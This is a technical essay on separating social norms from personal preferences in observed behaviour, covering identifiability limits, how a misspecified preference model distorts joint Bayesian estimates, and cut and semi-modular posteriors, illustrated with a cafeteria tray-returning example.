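Because of the threshold, one choice also reveals little about a belief. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) estimates beliefs from choices in experiments where the reward for a correct answer is known. If people always choose the better option, a range of beliefs fits their behaviour. If they choose with some randomness, the frequency of each choice shows how far the belief is from the threshold, so a researcher with the right model of the randomness can identify the beliefs.

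In the Alicante data, students who disliked being ahead appeared to expect less effort from their partners, and those who disliked being behind appeared to expect more. *Preference Based Subjective Beliefs* interprets this as evidence that preferences shape beliefs, since each expectation makes the disliked kind of inequality seem less likely. But these beliefs were inferred from effort choices, not reported by the students. If a student's attitude to inequality changed between the two games, or if the utility function was wrong, the resulting error could look like a belief that depends on preferences. The estimated preferences also enter the second stage as explanatory variables, so the earlier warnings about generated regressors apply.

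Estimating preferences first from a dictator game removes the influence of beliefs about what a partner will do, but the norm about giving can still affect choices. Carpenter and Robbett's results suggest that the estimated preference may already include part of that norm.

The reverse order doesn't always work in theory either. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that choices can identify one part of a person's utility even if the researcher doesn't know the person's beliefs. Choices identify only certain features of another part unless the researcher knows something about those beliefs. Once all of the utility is identified, the beliefs are too.

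### When the decision rule is unknown

All these designs assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, allowing for norms, beliefs and noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption, even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which scores each act in each situation, and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into acts. The planner includes biases and mistakes, and could also include a norm that makes people act against their wishes.

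Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed acts. More observation cannot help, because this is true even when the observer knows all the behaviour.

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For a diner who always returns trays, these would be:

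- The diner wants nothing and returns trays by rote.
- The diner wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The diner wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite preferences and acts against them. In the softmax rule, the probabilities depend on β·U, so reversing the signs of both β and every utility changes nothing. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which means assuming that people are more likely to choose what they like.

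Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, but this part of the result is weaker, and they offer it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. A similar argument in physics would treat the whole history of the universe as its initial conditions, so that the laws explained nothing, yet few people would conclude that simplicity is useless there. These objections weaken the case that simplicity favours absurd explanations, but they do not rule out the mirror-image explanation.

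Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would settle the rest, but they do not prove it. Ruling out the three absurd explanations by name would not be enough, because an observer could mix them, using one in some situations and another elsewhere.

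How much an observer has to assume also depends on what the inferred preferences will be used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions can recommend the same best acts but rank other courses of action differently, so even optimal behaviour may not reveal a person's full ranking. Knowing how a person is irrational may not be enough either. Many people give extra weight to immediate rewards and later regret it, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that their behaviour generally reveals too little to work out which policy would be best for them.

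Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the extra information comes from how a person decides. Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. An observer could tell them apart by knowing whether Alice was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, or by also seeing her play when she already knew Bob's hand, as long as she wanted the same thing both times.

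## How a wrong preference model distorts the norm estimate

Separating a norm from a preference always requires assumptions about what people want and how they act on it. A mistake in those assumptions affects only the preference estimate under plug-in estimation, but under joint estimation it also affects the norm estimate, because the observer uses behaviour as evidence about the norm too. Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, raised the general worry that a suspect source of information can have too much influence on the others under Bayes' theorem.

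### A norm that doesn't exist

The joint posterior for the norm is proportional to the posterior from the norm data, p(φ | X), times the feedback term, p(Y | φ). The feedback term averages over what people might want, so a wrong preference model directly changes the odds of a norm.

The visitor in the cafeteria assumed that three diners in ten want to return their trays, and so expected 77.5% of trays to be returned with a norm and 30.5% without one. Suppose there is no norm, but eight diners in ten want to return their trays. If the visitor sees seven out of ten diners return their trays, the visitor's probability of a norm rises from 0.50 to 0.96. A visitor who knew how many diners want to return their trays would have expected 73% of trays to be returned without a norm and 90% with one, so the same observations would have lowered that visitor's probability of a norm from 0.50 to 0.18.

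Watching more diners only makes the first visitor more confident that there is a norm. Each diner multiplies the odds of a norm by about 1.46 on average, and after fifty diners the odds usually exceed a million to one. Neither of the visitor's hypotheses predicts the true rate of 73%, but the norm hypothesis, which predicts 77.5%, is much closer than the no-norm hypothesis, which predicts 30.5%.

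The same thing happens with any misspecified model, meaning one that cannot match the process behind the data at any parameter value. Jacob and colleagues explain that, as data accumulate, the posterior generally concentrates on the values that fit best. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

KL(p*, p_φ) = Σ p*(y) · log(p*(y) / p_φ(y))

Here p*(y) is the true probability of an act y, and p_φ(y) is its probability under the model if the norm is φ. In the cafeteria, the divergence is 0.006 with a norm and 0.382 without one. Each new diner adds the difference, 0.376, to the log odds of a norm on average.

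With these numbers, the visitor will eventually become certain of a nonexistent norm if more than about 59% of diners like returning trays. A mistake about how people choose can have the same effect. Suppose three diners in ten do want to return their trays, but the return station is beside the exit, so half of those who don't care drop their trays off on the way out. The visitor assumed only one in twenty of these indifferent diners would. Diners now return 62% of trays without any norm, and the visitor again becomes certain that one exists.

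The false norm then distorts the preference estimate. In the cafeteria where eight in ten diners like returning trays, once the visitor is sure of the norm, they estimate a probability of 0.37 that a diner who returned a tray wanted to. The true probability is almost 0.99.

### An example where the true values are known

The example that Jacob and colleagues later reran also comes from Bayarri and colleagues' paper. The example has the same equations as the linear cafeteria model, but with a measurement bias in place of the preference, so reading it as a case of norms and preferences is an interpretation.

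Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 ratings and 1,000 acts with a true norm of 0 and a true preference of 1, so the diner takes trouble over the tray purely by choice. The prior for the norm is broad, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the preference also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is only 0.1. Anyone who uses it is almost certain beforehand that the preference is tiny, and the true value is ten standard deviations away. In the simulated data, the ratings averaged 0.06 and the acts 1.04. The formulas for normal distributions then give these estimates, with one posterior standard deviation after each:

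| Method | Norm (true value 0) | Preference (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.07 |
| Cut | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Plug-in | 0.06, treated as exact | 0.89 ± 0.03 |

Joint estimation attributes about half of the diner's preference to a norm, and the true norm and true preference are each about seven standard deviations from its estimates. The error comes from the feedback term. If the norm is φ, the model implies that the average act will be close to φ, with a variance of 0.011 (0.1² for the preference plus 1/1,000 for the noise). Joint estimation therefore treats the average act as a measurement of the norm, as precise as the mean of 91 ratings. The average act is 1.04 and the 100 real ratings average 0.06, so the estimated norm is about halfway between them.

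The cut estimate's 95% interval, 0.70 to 1.08, contains the true preference. The plug-in interval, 0.83 to 0.95, misses it because the plug-in method leaves out the uncertainty about the norm. Both estimates are somewhat too low because blocking the feedback protects only the norm estimate, and the mistaken prior still pulls the preference estimate towards zero.

To see the effect of more data, suppose the averages equal their expected values, 0 for the ratings and 1 for the acts. The cut estimate of the norm is then 0 in every row.

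| Ratings | Acts | Joint norm | Joint preference | Cut preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Observing more acts makes the joint estimate of the norm worse, because it adds precision to a misleading measurement. The damage is limited because the preference prior contributes a variance of 0.01 however many acts the researcher observes. The behaviour therefore never gets more weight than 100 ratings, and collecting more ratings outweighs it.

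No such limit applies if the model leaves out the preference and attributes all behaviour to the norm, because every act then counts as a full rating. With 100 ratings and 1,000 acts, the norm estimate is about 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Ten times as many ratings and acts would shrink the standard deviation to 0.01 but leave the estimate at 0.91, because that value best fits this mix of data. With the narrow prior, by contrast, the true values are still possible under the model, and enough ratings will reveal them.

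### Better predictions from worse estimates

Jacob and colleagues also scored the methods on how well they predicted the data. A method's score is the sum of the log probability densities it assigned to the observations, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Basis for the prediction | Score on ratings | Score on acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | −144.5 | |
| Prior alone, never updated | −151.4 | |
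| Joint | −165.0 | −1,423.2 |
| Acts alone | −188.8 | −1,402.7 |
| Cut | | −1,443.4 |
| Plug-in | | −1,443.4 |

The joint model predicts the acts better than the cut does, although its estimates of the norm and the preference are much worse. An act depends only on the sum of the two, which is truly 1, and the joint estimates add up to 0.99 while the cut estimates add up to 0.95. The narrow prior limits how far the preference estimate can rise, but joint estimation can still get close to the right sum by raising the norm estimate as well. The cut can't do this because it estimates the norm from the ratings alone. The gap in predictions is wider early on. After 100 acts averaging 1.04, the joint model predicts 0.71 for the next act and the cut predicts 0.55.

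The joint model's 20-point advantage over 1,000 acts means that it gave each act a probability about 2% higher on average. It loses about as many points on the ratings, over only 100 observations, and even a vague prior not updated on any data predicts them better.

Ignoring the ratings gives the best predictions of the acts, but it puts the norm at about 1.03 and the preference at about 0.01, almost the reverse of the truth. A researcher who chose a method by how well it predicted behaviour in this cafeteria would therefore choose the one that attributes the whole preference to a norm. The error would show up only if the diner went somewhere without a norm, where the diner would take 1 unit of trouble. The cut predicts 0.89, the joint model 0.47 and the estimate from the acts alone 0.01.

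Part of the trouble is that φ no longer has a single meaning. In the ratings module, it is what locals say they expect of one another. In the behaviour module, which allows for almost no preference, it is close to the diner's average behaviour, whatever the cause. These two quantities are 0 and 1 in the example, and the joint estimate of 0.52 describes neither. Jacob and colleagues note that the mismatch would be easier to see if each module had its own symbol for the parameter. The weights in Kuha and Bakk's survey data shifted for a similar reason when the control variables changed.

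*Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (Yu, Nott and Smith, 2021) shows why this matters for the other parameter too. In Plummer's cancer example, the suspect module contains a slope relating virus prevalence to cancer cases. The slope is useful only if "prevalence" still means the share of people infected, rather than whatever number fits the cancer data. A preference estimate likewise depends on the norm keeping its meaning, because the preference is what remains after subtracting the norm.

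For researchers who care about the parameters, Jacob and colleagues propose choosing an estimation method in two steps. The researchers first pick the norm estimate that best predicts the ratings. Then, among the methods that keep this norm estimate, they pick the one that best predicts the acts. In the example, this leads to cut estimation. The procedure takes φ to be whatever the ratings measure from the start, so it doesn't establish what φ means.

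The same procedure selected the cut in a simulated medical study where the suspect module had the wrong form, not just a bad prior. The first module estimated how likely each of 1,000 people was to receive a treatment, given their background. The second compared the outcomes of treated and untreated people with similar chances of treatment. The treatment had no effect. The cut and plug-in estimates were close to zero, but the joint estimate was too low. The joint model again predicted the outcomes slightly better than the cut, with a score of −646.2 against −648.7.

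### Checking for a conflict

The scores in the biased-data example contain a warning. The joint model does 20.5 points worse on the ratings than the ratings alone, and 20.5 points worse on the acts than the acts alone. The two differences are equal because each is the logarithm of the same ratio:

p(X) · p(Y) / p(X, Y)

The numerator is the probability of the data if each module has its own φ, and the denominator is the probability if the modules share one. Since e^20.5 is about 800 million, the data are about 800 million times more probable with separate values than with a shared one. A researcher who sees a ratio like this should doubt the joint model, even without knowing the true norm or preference.

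Yu and colleagues built a formal test around the difference between the joint and cut posteriors. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the norm from the ratings alone, then from the ratings and the behaviour, and measure the divergence between the two posteriors.
2. Draw a norm from the ratings-only posterior and a preference from its prior, and simulate behaviour from them.
3. Re-estimate the norm with the simulated behaviour and measure the divergence again.
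4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated divergence is at least as large as the real one.

If the real divergence is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the behaviour has moved the norm estimate further than we would expect if the model were right. In the linear example, the test amounts to checking whether the average act is surprising given the ratings and the prior. The model predicts an average of about 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The actual average is 1.04, almost seven standard deviations higher. Yu and colleagues ran the test with 100 simulated datasets, and the real divergence was far larger than any of the simulated ones.

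The real data in the cancer example also failed the test. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with data simulated from the model itself, the simulated data passed. This is some evidence that the test isn't prone to false alarms, though it comes from only one simulated dataset.

A conflict test cannot detect errors that cancel out. Suppose locals rate the norm at 1 although nobody feels pressure from it, and the diner has a preference of 1. The ratings and the acts both average 1, so the test shows no conflict, and the estimated preference is close to 0.

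The test also doesn't show which module is wrong. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes a similar check between two parts of a dataset, but the analyst must first check the model and prior for one part alone. With norms, this would mean checking whether the ratings fit their own model before looking at behaviour. That check would not detect the error if every local overstated the norm by the same amount.

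Scoring each group's predictions separately can sometimes locate the fault. Jacob and colleagues simulated 30 studies with ten observations each, 29 with a true mean of 1 and one with a true mean of 10. Their model gave the studies' means a normal prior centred on zero, which makes such an outlier very unlikely. Joint estimation accommodated the outlier partly by misestimating that study's noise. When they scored each study separately, the cut predicted the outlier better than joint estimation did, and the two methods were mostly comparable on the other 29. Nott and colleagues repeated a similar simulation 100 times with 100 groups, and the cut estimated the noise in the outlying group more accurately. In a cafeteria, the outlier might be one diner who cares intensely about tidiness. Scoring each diner separately would single that person out and suggest that the prior should allow for rare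 but extreme preferences.

### Repair the model or block the feedback?

Bayesians who defend joint inference can say that the conflict is useful because it reveals an error in the model. Blocking the feedback leaves that error in place, as the cut estimate of 0.89 for the preference shows, so it would be better to fix the preference model. This is easy in the example. If the standard deviation of the preference prior is 1 instead of 0.1, the behaviour counts for about one rating instead of 91. Joint estimation then gives 0.07 for the norm and 0.97 for the preference, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. This preference estimate is closer to the truth than the cut estimate was with the narrow prior. With the wider prior, cut and joint estimation give almost the same answer.

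Nott and colleagues agree that the natural response to a misspecified model is to improve it until it is good enough for the task. They recommend methods such as the cut when an analyst has decided to keep a flawed model, perhaps because a better one would need information that is hard to obtain or would be too complicated to interpret. This is often the case in preference inference, because nobody has a complete model of how people turn their wishes into choices, whereas a survey about the norm is cheap.

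Even a flawed preference model can improve the norm estimate if the flaw is small. *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (2024) restates an earlier result for the biased-data example. The ratings alone give a smaller average squared error for the norm than joint estimation does when

σ*² > 2σ² + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

Here σ is the standard deviation of the preference prior, σ* is the true typical size of preferences, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings and acts. With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.031, so joint estimation does better when σ* is below about 0.18. Preferences can therefore be nearly twice as large as the prior assumes before the feedback does more harm than good. With only 10 ratings, the threshold rises to 0.35. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes this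 as a bias-variance trade-off, in which limited information from a wrong module can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias.

At the usual 5% level, the conflict test detects a preference in the example more than half the time only if the preference is larger than about 0.28. If it is between 0.18 and 0.28, joint estimation is worse than using the ratings alone, but the test usually doesn't detect the preference. The harm in that range is modest, since the typical error in the norm estimate rises from 0.10 to at most about 0.14.

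Blocking the feedback also requires knowing which module to trust. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) shows that, in a related kind of model, estimates from the trusted parts converge on the true values if those parts are correctly specified, however wrong the suspect parts are. The choice is harder in larger models because, as Kock and colleagues note, m modules allow 2^m possible configurations of cuts.

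Ratings that average 0.06 and acts that average 1.04 could also come from a cafeteria where the preference model is right and the ratings are wrong. Perhaps locals feel a norm of strength 1 but are too polite to report it in a survey, and the diner has no preference. The joint estimate of the norm, 0.52, is then about half the true value, and the cut estimate, 0.06, misses almost all of it.

The same problem arises when a researcher tries to repair the model. Allowing for larger preferences removes the conflict and gives an estimated preference of 0.97. Keeping the narrow preference prior and allowing the ratings to be off by a constant, with a standard deviation of 1, also removes the conflict but gives an estimate of 0.02. The data barely favour one repair over the other, so the researcher needs other evidence to choose between them, such as how much trouble the diner takes in a place without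 a norm.

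## Cut posteriors: passing on uncertainty without feedback

A researcher who trusts the ratings but not the preference model can estimate the norm from the ratings alone and still allow for doubt about it. In the cafeteria examples, a formula gives the resulting cut posterior. For most models, researchers have to build it up from random draws:

1. Draw a norm φ from p(φ | X), its distribution given only the ratings.
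2. Draw a preference θ from p(θ | φ, Y), which uses the behaviour and treats that norm as true.
3. Record the pair and go back to step 1.

Suppose 25 locals give ratings that average 2, and one diner's acts average 3 over 400 meals. With flat priors, step 1 draws the norm from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. If the norm drawn is 2.15, step 2 draws the preference from a normal distribution with mean 3 − 2.15 = 0.85 and standard deviation 0.05. If the next norm is 1.90, the next preference comes from a distribution centred on 1.10. Over thousands of rounds, the preferences average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.206, which is the correct standard error for this example. The diner's behaviour enters only at step 2, so it doesn't affect how often each norm is drawn.

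### Why the obvious sampler fails

Step 2 is usually difficult, because few models allow direct draws from p(θ | φ, Y). The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some value of θ and changes it by a long series of random moves. The moves are designed so that, after enough of them, each value is approximately a draw from p(θ | φ, Y), though it still depends on the value before it.

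Alternating one move of φ with one move of θ saves time, but θ starts each move from a value suited to the old norm, and a single move may only partly adjust it to the new one. OpenBUGS, a program for Bayesian modelling, alternates in this way when a user inserts its "cut" function. Joint estimation avoids the problem because each move of φ takes the current θ into account, which the cut does not allow.

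The linear cafeteria model shows how large the error can be. Suppose each move leaves θ with a fraction ρ of its previous distance from the centre of its distribution and adds enough noise to keep the spread right. For a fixed norm, this sampler gives the correct answer whatever the value of ρ. If a new norm arrives before every move, however, the variance of θ settles at

0.0025 + 0.04 × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

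instead of 0.0425. At ρ = 0 the standard deviation is the correct 0.206, but it is 0.126 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.068 at ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to 0.05, the overconfident plug-in figure. A slow sampler therefore loses most of the uncertainty that the cut was meant to pass on.

Plummer found the same kind of failure in the study of virus prevalence and cancer in 13 countries. OpenBUGS can update θ in several ways, and Plummer ran three of them on the same model and data. Each ran twice from different starting points, and the two runs agreed, so the usual convergence check detected no problem. But the three methods gave three different distributions for the slope relating prevalence to cancer. The program's default method did not give the distribution closest to the right answer, and without a separate check, a user could not have told which method did.

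An extra step that accepts or rejects each move could correct the sampler in principle. To see what it would need, we can write the cut posterior as

p_cut(θ, φ) ∝ p(X, Y, θ, φ) / p(Y | φ)

The denominator is the feedback term. It is an average over every preference the person might have, and it has a formula only in very simple models. Joint estimation doesn't require calculating this term, so removing the feedback is harder than leaving it in.

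### Samplers that work

The most direct remedy is to make many moves of θ for each norm and keep only the last. In the linear example with ρ = 0.9, ten moves per norm raise the standard deviation from 0.068 to 0.148, and fifty raise it to 0.205. Plummer's benchmark was a version of this called multiple imputation, which runs a separate analysis for each of many drawn norms and pools the results. These analyses can run in parallel on different computers.

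With 1,000 draws of the prevalences, Plummer found that about 98% of the variance of the slope came from uncertainty about prevalence, so a plug-in analysis would have reported a standard error roughly one seventh of the correct size. Twenty draws and a formula that assumes a normal distribution were enough to estimate the centre and spread of the cut posterior, but the approximation was less accurate in the tails.

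Plummer also proposed moving φ from its old value to its new one in small equal steps and updating θ at each step. In the virus example, the answer barely changed when the number of steps rose from 64 to 128. The method is approximate, and the user has to find by trial how many steps are enough.

Yu and colleagues avoid the feedback term by treating the cut as an optimisation problem. The cut posterior is the closest distribution to the joint posterior, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that keep the distribution of φ inferred from the ratings. To see why, split the divergence into two parts. The first compares the distributions of φ, and it is constant because the ratings fix one and the joint posterior fixes the other. The second compares the distributions of θ given φ, and it is zero for the cut posterior because both distributions are then p(θ | φ, Y).

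A researcher can therefore choose a convenient family of distributions, fit the part for φ to the ratings, hold it fixed, and bring the rest as close as possible to the joint posterior. This approach, called variational inference, was about ten times faster than MCMC in Yu and colleagues' work. But they show that the simplest family, which treats φ and θ as independent, gives the distribution of θ at a single point estimate of φ. In the linear cafeteria model, the standard deviation would again be 0.05.

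These variational methods also need the ratings and the norm model, which the researcher studying behaviour may not have. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (Song, Pramanik and Datta, 2025) presents a method that needs only draws of φ. It trains a neural network to turn a value of φ and random noise into a value of θ. Training makes the distribution of the network's output as close as possible to p(θ | φ, Y), on average over the supplied draws. A survey team could then publish a few thousand draws of its norm estimates without releasing any respondent's answers.

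Multiple imputation can also start from published draws, but it needs a separate run for each draw, whereas the network is trained on all of them together. Song and colleagues prove that, for a given dataset, their approximation approaches the true cut posterior if the network is flexible enough and there are enough draws. Any mistake in the published draws carries over into the result.

### The cut and two-step estimation

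Jacob and colleagues describe the cut as a probabilistic version of a two-step estimator. Pompe and colleagues show that, as data accumulate, the cut posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the two-step estimate. Its variance for θ matches the Murphy–Topel formula for separate samples of raters and choosers.

The cut posterior's variance is correct if each module describes its own noise correctly and the noise in the two kinds of data is uncorrelated. In the earlier example, where 100 diners each give one rating and return one tray, the cut posterior has a variance of 2/100 whatever the correlation r between the two kinds of noise, while the true variance is (2 − 2r)/100. At r = 0.5 the cut posterior's 95% intervals are too wide and contain the true preference 99% of the time, and at r = −0.5 they are too narrow and contain it 89% of the time.

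Pompe and colleagues ran a simulation with both kinds of fault. Each of 1,000 observations had a measurement of θ₁ and an outcome that was modeled as θ₁ + θ₂x plus noise. We can read θ₁ as the norm, x as how messy the dining table is, and θ₂ as how much more trouble a diner takes when it is messier. The table below shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the value that the two-step estimate converges to. The bootstrap columns are for Pompe and colleagues' own method, which refits both steps with random weights.

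| Quantity | Cut, noise as assumed | Bootstrap, noise as assumed | Cut, noise larger and correlated | Bootstrap, noise larger and correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| θ₂ | 93% | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| θ₁ + θ₂ | 93% | 94% | 84% | 94% |

The cut's intervals for θ₁ are right in both cases, because they depend only on the first module. For the other quantities the bootstrap is more reliable, and Pompe and colleagues recommend it for intervals with this kind of coverage. They find the cut posterior easier to justify in small samples, where the large-sample theory behind the bootstrap offers little support.

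Good coverage in this table does not mean that the methods recovered the true parameter values. The simulated outcomes also included a constant of 1 that the model left out, as if diners took some trouble out of habit. The true values were θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, but with unlimited data the two-step estimate of θ₂ would be 1.5, because the slope absorbs part of the missing constant. The joint estimates would be 0.33 for θ₁ and 1.33 for θ₂. The cut posterior therefore estimates the norm correctly, unlike the joint posterior, but its estimate of the preference is further from the true value because, without feedback, the model's error affects only θ₂.

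### Is it a legitimate way to update?

A strict Bayesian can object that the cut isn't conditioning on the evidence. This is why the visitor who plans to use it expects in advance that their probability that the diner wants to return the tray will rise from 0.30 to 0.36.

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, reply that the cut is coherent within a broader theory of updating. In this theory, a loss function measures how badly each parameter value fits the data, and the updated probability is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). Ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case where the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. For the cut, the loss is

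−log p(X | φ) − log p(Y | θ, φ) + log p(Y | φ)

The last term penalises a norm for making the behaviour probable, and this penalty exactly cancels the reward the second term would give after averaging over preferences.

The exponential form comes from a requirement called order coherence. Frazier and Nott (2022) explain in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* that updating on one part of the data and then the rest must give the same result as updating on everything at once. The cut posterior meets this requirement in the cafeteria example. If the same diner returns a tray at two meals, the probability of the wish is 0.99 without a norm and 0.44 with one. The norm stays at even odds, so the cut answer is 0.72, whether the visitor updates after each meal or once at the end. To get 0.72 by updating after each meal, the visitor has to keep a separate estimate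 for each possible norm, because the single figure of 0.63 after the first meal does not contain enough information.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Order coherence is a weaker requirement than Bayes' rule, and a visitor who satisfies it still expects to become more convinced of the wish. The theory also allows many loss functions, so it shows that the cut is consistent but not that its loss is the right one. The better argument for the cut is that it can be more accurate when the preference model is wrong.

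### Lost evidence and inherited errors

When the preference model is right, the cut discards useful information. In the linear example with 100 other diners, the standard error on the first diner's preference stays at about 0.2 with the cut, compared with 0.10 with joint estimation.

Song and colleagues defend the loss for quantities that many studies share. Climate forecasts and pollution estimates, for example, feed into many health studies, and it would be strange for each study's data to revise them. A national survey of norms could play the same role. Song and colleagues also point out that the shared quantity often comes first causally, as pollution comes before illness. This argument is weaker for norms, because people learn what others expect partly by watching what others do, so behaviour can be evidence about the norm and even a cause of it.

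The cut also protects the norm estimate only from errors in the preference model. If the ratings in the biased-data example are low only because locals are too polite to admit to a norm, and the diner has no preference, the cut's preference estimate of 0.89 is further from the truth than the joint estimate of 0.47. The cut estimates the norm from the ratings alone, so it underestimates the norm and attributes the rest of the behaviour to the diner's tastes.

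Part of the fault is that p(φ | X) expresses only the sampling error in the ratings. A researcher who suspects politeness can also allow for a constant error in the ratings, with a standard deviation of 1. The cut then estimates the preference at 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so the true value of zero is no longer implausible. The centre of the posterior has hardly moved, though, because the cut prevents the researcher from using the behaviour to learn which way the ratings err. Joint estimation with the same allowance gave 0.02.

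### How the cut shrinks the norm's effect

Even if both modules are correct, the cut estimate can be biased when a study covers many acts and has few ratings of each. Suppose there are 1,000 acts whose true norms φ have variance 1. Each act's mean rating X has error variance 0.25, so its reliability is 0.8. People's inclination towards an act is 0.50φ plus noise with variance 1, and the researcher wants to estimate the coefficient, 0.50.

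Given the rating, the best guess at an act's norm is 0.8X, and the true norm varies around it with variance 0.2. Cut estimation therefore draws each norm as 0.8X plus noise with that variance, then regresses behaviour on the drawn norms. This noise is independent of behaviour, so the covariance between behaviour and the drawn norms is 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The variance of the drawn norms is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The estimated coefficient is therefore 0.40 / 1 = 0.40, which is 80% of the true value.

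Plugging in 0.8X without the noise is unbiased here. The covariance is still 0.40, but the variance is 0.80, so the coefficient is 0.50, the true value. The cut estimate is biased. With 1,000 acts, its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.47, which excludes the true value, and more acts would only narrow it around 0.40.

The bias also affects the coefficients on other motives. In the earlier example where more appropriate acts also pay better, suppose we draw the norms from their distribution given the rating and the payoff, but not the behaviour. The estimated coefficient on the norm is then 0.36 instead of 0.50, and the one on the payoff is 0.38 instead of 0.30. The raw ratings gave the same estimates.

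Researchers face the same difficulty when they impute a missing explanatory variable. They are usually advised to let the outcome inform the imputed values, because values drawn without it are too weakly related to the outcome. The cut is designed to prevent this. The other solution is regression calibration, a method from work on measurement error that Plummer mentions as a kind of sequential analysis. It replaces each noisy measurement with its expected true value, as 0.8X does here.

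Regression calibration is exact only when behaviour depends linearly on the norm. In a softmax choice model it is an approximation, which works best when little uncertainty about each norm remains. Its standard errors also need correcting. Joint estimation avoids the bias if its model is right, because it estimates norms from choices as well as ratings, so an act that people choose unusually often gets a higher estimated norm than its rating alone would suggest.

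Pompe and colleagues' large-sample theorem doesn't rule out this bias, because it applies when the first module has a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data about them. Here, each new act adds another norm to estimate. Ten times as many raters would reduce the error variance to 0.025 and raise the cut estimate from 0.40 to 0.49.

### Letting some feedback through

Carmona and Nicholls introduced a family of distributions between the cut and the joint posterior, which they call semi-modular inference. An influence parameter γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much the behaviour affects the norm:

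p_γ(φ) ∝ p(φ | X) · ∫ p(Y | θ, φ)^γ p(θ) dθ

The preference θ is then drawn from p(θ | φ, Y), as in the cut and joint posteriors. The integral equals one at γ = 0, which gives the cut posterior, and is the full feedback term at γ = 1, which gives the joint posterior. Because the draw of θ uses the full likelihood of the behaviour, a low γ weakens only the behaviour's influence on the estimate of the norm. An older method raises the suspect likelihood to a power everywhere, which also weakens the evidence about the preference.

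In the cafeteria with one returned tray, γ = 0.5 puts the probability of a norm at 0.67 and of the wish at 0.54. The cut gave 0.50 and 0.63, and the joint posterior gave 0.72 and 0.51, so half influence is closer to the joint answer. In the biased-data example, where the true norm is 0 and the true preference is 1, the effect is much stronger:

| Influence γ | Weight of the acts, in ratings | Norm estimate | Preference estimate | Predicted act |
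|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1 (joint) | 91 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Raising the likelihood of the acts to a power of γ = 0.5 removes less than a tenth of their weight. With 1,000 acts, it is like observing 500, which is still plenty. The mistake is in the prior on preferences, which the power does not change. Anyone who picks γ = 0.5 as a cautious compromise would therefore get almost the full contamination.

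Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, use a simpler mixture. They draw the norm from the joint posterior with probability ω and from the cut posterior otherwise. For a single quantity of interest, their rule for setting ω is

ω = (variance under the cut − variance under the joint) / (cut estimate − joint estimate)²

with a maximum of 1. The numerator is the precision gained by using the feedback, and the denominator is how far the feedback moves the estimate. A large move suggests that the second module is wrong.

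For the norm in the biased-data example, the rule gives ω = 0.0047/0.216, or about 0.02, which is nearly a complete cut. If the acts had averaged 0.30 instead of 1.04, ω would be 0.36. If they had averaged 0.16, the formula would give about 2, so ω would be set to its maximum and the researcher would use the joint posterior.

### When a compromise does better

Frazier and Nott compare the methods when the second module has an error that shrinks as the sample grows, staying about as large as the sampling noise. No test can then detect the error reliably. They prove that the joint posterior has the smallest variance here but some bias. The cut posterior has no bias in φ and less bias overall, but more variance.

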